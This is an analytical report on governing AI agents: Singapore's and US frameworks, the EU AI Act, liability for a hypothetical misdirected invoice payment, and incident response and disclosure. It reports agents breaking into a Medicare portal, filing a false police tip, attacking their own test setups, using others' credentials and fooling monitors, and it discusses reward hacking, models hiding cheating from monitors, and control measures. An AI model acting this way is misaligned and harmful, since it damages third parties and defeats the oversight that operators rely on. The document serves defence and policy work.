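- To make people meaningfully accountable, the company defines the points at which a person must approve. A clerk might confirm every new bank account.
- Technical controls apply throughout the agent's life. The company tests it before release and lets it connect only to listed services, such as the bank and the accounts inbox.
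- To enable users to act responsibly, the company tells its clerks what the agent can do and trains them to supervise it.

This approach is more permissive than the Five Eyes rule, and more realistic for a company that has already connected its agent to a bank. The ministry cites making payments as an example of what agents can do, and asks deployers to control the risk rather than avoid all sensitive work. The weakness is that deployers judge whether their own use is suitable, and a company hoping to save money has a reason to decide that it is.

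The ministry's guidance pays more attention to users than most security guidance does, and it identifies automation bias as a challenge to accountability. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved many dangerous commands, so naming an approver won't achieve much by itself.

IMDA released version 1.5 of its agentic AI governance framework on 20 May. The update adds practices and case studies on third-party agents, multi-agent systems and automation bias (Baker McKenzie, 2026). MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) names PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google among the companies in the case studies. The law firm Rajah & Tann, one of whose partners contributed to the update, says the additions are meant to show organisations how others have applied the recommendations. Such company accounts can show that a safeguard is workable inside a large business,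 but finding out whether it prevents harm would require comparing agents with and without it.

The framework is voluntary. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026) describes Singapore as relying on existing laws, voluntary frameworks and sector-specific guidance, with no general AI statute. The principle that humans are ultimately accountable also doesn't specify which humans are responsible.

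On 14 October IMDA launched a starter kit for testing agents. The Straits Times reports that it covers how an agent reached its result as well as whether the result was right. Testers check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. These checks would catch an invoice agent that paid the right amount but skipped the purchase-order check, which a test of outcomes alone would miss. IMDA developed the kit with government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents.

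CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported on 6 October that Singapore's government was considering stricter rules as AI systems become more autonomous, although no one had reported an attack by an unsupervised agent on its own agencies. The next day, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) quoted a minister as saying that the government was reviewing its frameworks to account for agents.

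### The US standards initiative

The United States has put most of its effort into standards that companies can adopt voluntarily. CAISI, the NIST centre that helped run the hijacking competition, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out three strands of work:

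- On industry-led standards, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and produces voluntary guidelines. It also works to keep American leadership in international standards bodies.
- On open protocols, NIST looks for barriers that stop different companies' agents and tools from working together. The National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source software, including agent protocols.
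- On research, NIST studies how agents can prove their identity and develops security evaluations. It wants the evaluations to inform protocol design and to help customers compare products.

The strands depend on one another. A shared protocol would let the invoice agent exchange messages with any supplier's agent, but a fraudster's agent could use the same protocol, so the company also needs a standard way to check whom it is dealing with.

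By December 2026 the clearest progress was on identity. In February NIST had mostly asked questions, such as whether an agent's identity should persist or last only for one task (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). In October Booth (2026), two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE proposed ten design principles in response, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (summarised in Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). Each agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. Its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be logged in a record it cannot alter.

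Preventing the confused deputy problem requires combining several of these principles: tracked delegation, least privilege, rules kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that are always the same given the same facts. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards do not yet fully meet every principle. Demonstrations for businesses and consumers are still to come, followed by a practice guide with example designs and build details.

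On 9 November NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and possible mitigations, with comments open until 18 December. A shared vocabulary could reduce the confusion caused by each list of threats using its own names. The October incident practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Ten months after the launch, deployers had principles and drafts to work from, but the practice guide showing how to build such a system was unfinished.

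Voluntary standards can still carry some force. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers require. For example, a bank could require compliance before connecting an agent to its payment service, and the invoice company would then have a contractual duty to comply even though no law requires it. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care might also look at published guidance, though a company that departed from it could argue that its own safeguards were just as good.

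### How an agent fits the EU's AI Act

The AI Act doesn't mention agents as a category. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) and that the agent as a whole usually counts as an AI system. In that case, the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models and its rules for AI systems both apply. The Commission adds that its views are "only preliminary" and that the term "AI agent" has no legal definition.

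The duties for models fall on the developer, whatever the model is later used for. The developer must document the model and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission notes that autonomy and tool use can be decisive in whether it designates a model as carrying systemic risk. It also expects developers of these models to consider agentic use when they manage risk.

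Duties under the AI Act depend on what a system is for. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, toys or vehicles (Annex I), or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing (Annex III). The builder of a high-risk system must, among other things, manage its risks and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs.

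An agent that only pays business suppliers is probably not high-risk, because paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Such an agent can lose a company $50,000 in one step, but the Act is meant mainly to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and less to prevent companies' losses from bad payments.

An agent with no fixed job is harder to classify. Suppose the builder sells it as an assistant for any office task, and a customer uses it first to pay invoices and then to rank job applicants. The software, model and permissions are the same for both tasks, but only ranking applicants is on the Annex III list. Classification under the Act depends on the purpose the builder intended, as shown in the system's instructions and sales material, and "any office task" could be read as covering both uses or as specifying neither.

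An agent's builder could state in its instructions that nobody may use the agent for recruitment. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the builder's duties. A company that used the agent for recruitment anyway might therefore owe technical documentation for software it didn't write. It is unclear whether a single request from one manager is enough to change the purpose, and employees can easily make such requests when an agent has a web browser and an inbox.

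The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, help with some of this. They create no new obligations, as Ahmadi and Haas (2026) note, but show how the Commission reads the existing ones. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, since a person who approves the ranking doesn't change what the system is for. So the company can reduce the danger by adding an approver, but it would still have the high-risk duties. According to p4sc4l, a newsletter, the draft also covers builders who claim that no single module makes the decision. This matters for teams of agents, where one may read applications, another score them and a third write the shortlist. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

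Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety components of regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Other parts of the Act already apply. The Commission highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require safeguards in an agent's design. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also covered agents meant to interact with people or generate content. For example, an agent that negotiates with a supplier's staff may need to make clear that it is an AI system. But the Act's high-risk requirements were delayed by 16 months, and until they apply, a company can use an agent to rank applicants without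 meeting them, although laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a European Commission list of further planned guidelines, including one on responsibilities along the chain of companies behind an AI system. The Commission has also invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

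### Who answers for one wrong payment

Suppose the invoice company owes Hartley Supplies $12,500. The agent uses another firm's plug-in to match each invoice to a supplier number, and after an update the plug-in returns the number for Hartley Services, a different company in the database. The model detects that the names don't match but makes the payment anyway. The deployer had switched off approval for payments under $50,000 to registered suppliers, so no clerk checks the payment. Hartley Services has no right to the money but goes bankrupt before anyone asks for it back.

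Government guidance advises companies to prepare for the question of who is liable when an agent causes a loss, but doesn't answer it. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. In one of their scenarios, several agents approve payments or update records, and nobody can establish which component or design choice caused an error. Singapore's framework points most naturally to the deployer as the responsible party, because the deployer chose how to use the agent and set the checkpoints. A company's internal policy can't make a plug-in's supplier pay for a loss, even if it makes the finance director responsible for the agent.

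Hartley Supplies has the simplest claim, because the company that ordered its goods still owes it $12,500, whichever program went wrong. A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), shows that a court may give little weight to the software's role in such a dispute. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected what it took to be an argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

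*Moffatt* is a useful guide to a deployer's liability to outsiders, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts. It also involved a chatbot that only gave information, which a person then acted on. No software supplier was a party to the case, so the tribunal had no reason to decide whether the airline could recover its loss from anyone else.

The invoice company would next look to its contracts. Suppose a court or arbitrator finds the plug-in's supplier 50% at fault, the model developer 20% and the company itself 30%. If L is the loss, sᵢ is a supplier's share of the fault and cᵢ is the most that its contract requires it to pay, the company recovers

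R = Σ min(sᵢL, cᵢ)

Without caps, the company would recover 70% of the loss, or $8,750. But if the plug-in contract limits liability to a year's fees of $600 and the model developer's contract limits it to $1,200, the company recovers only $1,800. It would bear $10,700, or about 86% of the loss, despite being only 30% at fault. The figures are invented, but they show why a deployer should read the liability clauses before connecting an agent to a bank account. The company could recover even less if the plug-in were free and open-source, since such software commonly comes with no warranty.

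The bank is unlikely to pay compensation, because it received a valid request made with the company's own credential and would normally treat the payment as authorised. That could change if the bank had promised to enforce a rule, such as a list of permitted payees, and failed to do so.

A Singapore case comes closer to this problem because programs on both sides made the deals. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine accidentally cut its pricing program off from outside market data. B2C2's trading program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, using a fallback price its programmer had set for when prices were missing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. The Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract, under which completed trades were irreversible.

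Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and therefore void. That defence depends partly on what the other side knew, and a program has no knowledge of its own. The majority therefore considered the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, and found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake. One judge disagreed and would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning about the prices.

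The majority's method in *Quoine* works because the programs were deterministic and followed fixed rules, so a court could find the person who had chosen the fallback price and ask why. Nobody chose to pay Hartley Services. The model's developer trained a general system, the company asked it to pay the week's invoices, and the model produced the tool call. A court could question the person who switched off approval, but that would explain only why nobody stopped the payment. The result in *Quoine* may still be a fair guide, since the company whose own system had failed bore the loss when no contract term shifted it.

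Legislation adds little for this company. The AI Act provides for fines and corrective orders but doesn't give a business a claim for damages. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes it easier for an injured person to sue its maker. But it compensates individuals for harms such as injury and damage to private property, so this company could not use it to recover a bad payment. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. To recover a loss, a business must still rely mainly on its contracts and national negligence law, and negligence claims for purely financial losses are often difficult.

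### New rules for agents or existing law

Existing law handles the relationship between a deployer and outside parties fairly well. *Moffatt* was decided without a statute about chatbots, and the Hartley Supplies case would not require one about agents. Holding a company responsible for its agent's payments also gives it a reason to limit them, without requiring regulators to predict how agents will work in two years. The Commission takes a similar view of the AI Act, concluding that its existing definitions cover agents.

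A statute about agents would also have to define them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions differ on whether a fixed script counts, and the Commission calls the boundary between agents and other AI blurry. If the duties applied only to software that chooses its own steps, a company might avoid them by running the same model inside a simple script. A definition that included anything that automates a task would also cover payroll software that has run without trouble for decades.

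Some assumptions behind existing rules hold less well for agents. The AI Act's high-risk category depends on someone being able to state a system's purpose before it goes on sale, which is much easier for a credit-scoring program than for a general office assistant. Access rules often depend on the holder of a credential being a person who can be questioned afterwards. Gekker and colleagues argue that traditional security measures and governance frameworks may no longer be enough once agents can act against the systems they run on. The specialists they consulted ranked a risk-management framework for agents tenth in importance among AI security priorities and fourth in cost-effectiveness. Independent reviewers checked the paper for bias from its authors' commercial interests.

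The wrong payment suggests a narrower case for new rules. Existing law can make the invoice company pay Hartley Supplies, but the company can recover its loss from the plug-in's supplier only if it can show what the plug-in returned, what the model did with it and which settings were active. Three firms may hold the records that show this, and two of them have a reason to withhold them. A rule could require firms to keep these records for a fixed period and give them to anyone in the chain who has suffered a loss. This would help whichever law the court applied. The rule could cover all software that makes payments on someone's behalf, so nobody would have to define an agent. The company would still have to negotiate the liability caps.

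## Responding to incidents and disclosing them

Once the invoice agent has paid the wrong firm, the company has to work out what happened, keep it from happening again and tell whoever was affected. Security teams call this incident response, and NIST has published advice on it since 1991. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes the current guide, the third revision of Special Publication 800-61. The guide is for every organisation's response team but covers only cybersecurity incidents, in which an AI system can be the victim or target.

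### Why ordinary procedures fit agents poorly

A response team usually looks for an intruder, locks them out and repairs the damage. If the agent itself did the damage, there may be no intruder. Its credentials are valid, the company's own computers may be working properly, and the harm may have happened on someone else's computers. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, NIST treated reward hacking and specification gaming as malfunctions and proposed separate recommendations for them.

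Reproducing the failure is harder too. An engineer can usually give an ordinary program the same input and watch the same bug appear, but a language model's output varies between runs. If an agent misbehaves with probability p each time, the number of independent reruns needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Reproducing a fault that appears in 1% of runs takes about 299 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Twenty clean reruns prove little, since they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fault rate of up to about 14%. A model can also behave better in the original run than in the reruns. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack on its own in the real incident but continued it in most later reruns.

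Several companies often hold the evidence about an incident. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a customer who pays an outside firm to test an AI system and learns months later that the firm had set up the test environment wrongly. Only the firm's records can show whether the customer's own runs used the faulty set-up. The commentary proposes that every test leave a "receipt", much as software teams record which version ran, what settings it used and who approved it.

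Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation that does not know the extent of a problem may suspend far more of its systems than it needs to.

### The ten practices, stage by stage

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for control incidents. National Law Review sets them out in five stages, from preparation to reporting.

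Preparation covers practices 1 and 2. The operator gives the agent only the access its task needs, runs it on machines used for only one run, and lets it contact only listed network addresses through a monitored gateway. The operator also looks for ways an agent could keep running or get back in after a shutdown. The agencies single out copying the model's weights (its trained parameters) and running a model where it can't be monitored. Operators should expect agents to find misconfigurations often and exploit them. Restricting network access to listed addresses would probably have contained Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

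Organisations also prepare by rehearsing incidents, scoring their severity and setting up a channel through which outsiders can report problems. Senior leaders must be satisfied that the risk is acceptable before a training run, test or deployment starts. One assessment can cover many runs, which saves work, but a single wrong assumption about the network then affects all of them. The Vanguard USA adds that operators should have both people and AI systems attack their own controls before relying on them, but should use AI systems for this only where a stray action couldn't harm anything critical.

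To detect incidents (practices 3 and 4), the operator first defines what each agent may do, then monitors the model, the harness, the host computer and the network. The operator can also plant canaries, such as a fake password that no legitimate task requires. If anyone uses the password, an agent has probably exceeded its permitted limits.

The false tip that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police shows why it matters how an agent's limits are defined. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. A list of permitted actions, such as reading and clicking links, would have excluded the tip without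 anyone having to anticipate police websites.

Operators should also deny agents access to the monitors and their logs, and treat the text a monitor reads as a possible attack on it. Text can fool a monitor built on a language model, as Mythos 5's reasoning did, apparently unintentionally.

In the response stage (practices 5 and 6), the operator saves the model's weights, the test environment, the network logs, the reasoning and the tool calls, including those that the harness rejected. Rejected calls can reveal what the agent was trying to do. People verify the key facts, and models from a different family cross-check them, presumably because a model from the same family might make the same mistakes. Meanwhile the operator shuts down the affected runs automatically, pauses similar agents, revokes the credentials that the agent reached and removes any hidden way back in. Monitor failure or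 tampering should also be grounds for a shutdown.

One practice, number 7, covers recovery. The operator rebuilds from versions it has verified, confirms that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and checks that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. One way to check the controls is to replay the recorded sequence of actions. This largely avoids the problem of behaviour that doesn't repeat, because the model doesn't have to misbehave again. But it tests the controls against only one sequence, and the next agent may take different actions.

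The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery" after incidents during training. If a developer penalises every run that a monitor flags, the model may learn to stop cheating or to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and the number of flags falls in both cases. The developer therefore needs a way to correct the behaviour without teaching the model to hide it.

Practices 8 to 10 cover reporting, which continues throughout the other stages. The operator notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to its target, and shares timelines and transcripts with their response teams. It makes any reports the law requires, then voluntarily tells NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. It then informs the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting,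 and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body, distinguishes continuous sharing, which helps everyone learn, from formal notification to an authority. The operator still needs to notify victims directly in either case, because they may have a vulnerability to fix immediately.

The ten practices draw on SP 800-61 and on the experience of NIST's AI centre in securely testing leading models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Those sources are a reasonable basis for a first version, but they don't show which practices prevent the most harm or which an operator should fund first.

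### What deployers and victims get from them

CISA describes the document's audience as organisations that train and test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. It adds that the practices "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents", and its preparation advice mentions deployments.

The invoice company could use many of these practices. It can narrow the agent's access, keep logs where the agent can't reach them, rehearse a shutdown, and test its new rules by replaying a bad payment. But it can't preserve the weights of a model it rents or pause similar agents at other companies, and it may never see the model's full reasoning. It depends on its suppliers for those steps, so a deployer that wants to follow the practices should start with its contracts.

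A TechRadar opinion article argues that the document doesn't cover outside parties affected by incidents. By its author's count, about half of the roughly 30 disclosed cases reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time.

That criticism is partly unfair, since practice 8 is about notifying such parties. But it gives them only a right to expect a message, and hardly anything to do before or after it arrives. As the agencies could point out, ordinary guidance covers most of what the victim of a break-in needs to do, whether the intruder is a person or a program. But it doesn't cover how to find out which laboratory's agent broke in, or what records to request from that laboratory.

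The article's objection about identity is stronger. The document's monitoring layers leave out access tokens and the accounts through which a deployed agent acts. The services that host those accounts also keep records, which are evidence the agent didn't write. The same gap affects shutdown, because the document tells an operator to revoke the credentials "under the organization's control". Agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic used other people's credentials, which only the owners or the issuing services could cancel. Owners who haven't heard about the theft have no reason to cancel them, so slow notification is a security problem as well as a discourtesy.

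The article recommends that companies record who owns each agent, what it can access and which model it runs on, and that they include notification terms in every contract with an agent vendor. It also recommends that companies publish their own near-misses, on the grounds that a laboratory can see what its agent requested but often can't see the effect of the request.

The Five Eyes guide, whose authors include CISA and the NSA, came out more than five months before the NIST document, although National Law Review calls the latter the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents. The publication's forecast that the NIST practices will become a benchmark for reasonable care is more plausible, given how courts and customers have used other NIST guidance. If that happens, deployers could be judged against steps that only a model developer can take.

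### What NIST plans to do next

NIST's Internal Report 8621 summarises the workshop of 14 May 2026, which drew more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. They identified gaps similar to those described above. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to many services, and investigators may be unable to reproduce what the agent did. Participants asked for containment based on an agent's permissions and for records of its reasoning.

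They also treated purchasing as part of incident response. Vendors, resellers and cloud providers may hold the technical records and control repairs. A customer that has not negotiated audit rights, prompt notification and a commitment to keep evidence may have to ask for them as a favour during an incident. For the invoice company, a useful clause would require the plug-in's vendor to keep a copy of every supplier number the plug-in returns.

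Keeping more evidence can conflict with privacy rules, because prompts, outputs and tool records may contain bank details and private messages that those rules require a company to delete. Workshop participants recognised this conflict, and National Law Review advises companies to reconcile their evidence-keeping practices with their retention schedules before an incident.

NIST intends to revise SP 800-61. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The division is sensible, but an event like the attack on Hugging Face would belong in both parts, because Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion and OpenAI with a malfunction of its own agents. The two teams would follow different parts while trying to reconstruct the same events.

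NIST also plans to revise its guides on logging and information sharing, set up a community of interest to exchange lessons, and work on tracing what AI systems do. It has set no deadlines for these plans. In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks but would not regulate anyone. Such a board could help when evidence is split among vendors, but only if it had the power to obtain their records.

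### How long it took to tell the victims

A delay in disclosure has at least two parts. Time to detect runs from the event until the developer discovers it, and time to notify runs from that discovery until the developer tells the victim. Press accounts often give only one number. Two incidents from 2026 have enough public dates to separate them:

| | Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) |
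|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer discovered it | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Developer told the victim | 10 September | 7 October |
| Time to detect | At most 54 days | 72 days |
| Time to notify | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

The Medicare dates are from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. Australia's prime minister gave the delay as 84 days, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts them from 18 June to 10 September. The delay was 83 days when both dates are in the same time zone. The extra day seems to come from mixing time zones, because the agent broke in early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco, and the email arrived on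 10 September Australian time.

The 72 days in Philadelphia were all time to detect. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) gives the same dates, citing a police statement in which the department called the delay "unacceptable".

The total delays were almost equal, but the companies had different problems. Anthropic took ten weeks to discover what its model had done and then told the police within nine days. OpenAI knew by 12 August, possibly earlier, and took at least four more weeks to send an email. It attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Better monitoring would have helped Anthropic most, while OpenAI also needed a faster way to report what it found.

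A reporting deadline would shorten only the time between discovery and notification. The Vanguard USA mentions a US Senate bill that would give the Pentagon's big AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents. If OpenAI had been required to warn victims within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, at least 26 days sooner. The Philadelphia police's 81-day wait would have been six days shorter. A strict deadline can also lead companies to send early messages that turn out to be wrong, but a short warning that OpenAI was still investigating would have let Services Australia examine its portal in August.

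The Australian documents also show delays at the receiving end. OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox for security tips, and Services Australia's staff first read the message almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute were told nine days after the email. Services Australia's security chief explained that his team had focused on verification and repair, as for any cyber incident. That order of work was reasonable, but it meant that the government's AI specialists heard late about an incident caused by the agent's behaviour.

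Both incidents appear to have done little harm. The OpenAI agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The police website's filter marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. The same delays would have mattered far more if either incident had been worse.

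Logs may also expire before an investigation is finished. The TechRadar article notes that many organisations keep logs for 90 days. On that schedule, the records of 19 June would have expired on 17 September, and Services Australia was still checking its logs against OpenAI's account on 18 September. The article adds that Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. Logs of those breaches kept for 90 days would have expired by then.

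Telling the public is a separate step, and a victim may want to delay it. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six cases that didn't include the Medicare breach. Cases that affect a third party go on its "Slow Track", where OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Two days later, the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would seek agreement that OpenAI wouldn't go public without mutual consent. Secrecy makes sense while a portal is still vulnerable, but this one was already offline, and a warning might have helped other agencies with similar software.

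### What is public about agents in ordinary use

These cases became public because developers searched their own test records. Much less is known about the agents that businesses and consumers use every day. The best survey is the 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026. For each of 30 prominent agents, they recorded information in 45 fields on matters such as design, capabilities, autonomy and safety. They drew on public documents and correspondence with developers.

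A review of 30 agents found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them (83%) and no information about outside testing for 23 (77%). Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

A developer that publishes no test results may still have tested its agent thoroughly, perhaps keeping the results private to avoid showing attackers where the product is weak. But customers can't tell that developer from a careless one that also publishes nothing. The Index describes the market before the incidents of summer 2026, so some of these developers may have published more since.

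Surveys such as the Cloud Security Alliance's, which gives a figure of 65%, try to fill the gap by asking deployers about incidents. Respondents could reasonably count a deleted database, a leaked file or an email that an agent sent to the wrong colleague as an "agent-related incident", and firms with better monitoring will find more of all three.

Even with a strict definition, the percentage would be a poor measure of how risky an agent is, because it depends on how many agents each firm runs. If incidents are independent and equally likely for every agent, a result of 65% implies that about 1% of agents had an incident when firms run 100 agents each, but about 10% when they run 10 each. A survey could distinguish these cases by also asking firms how many agents they ran and how many incidents each agent had.
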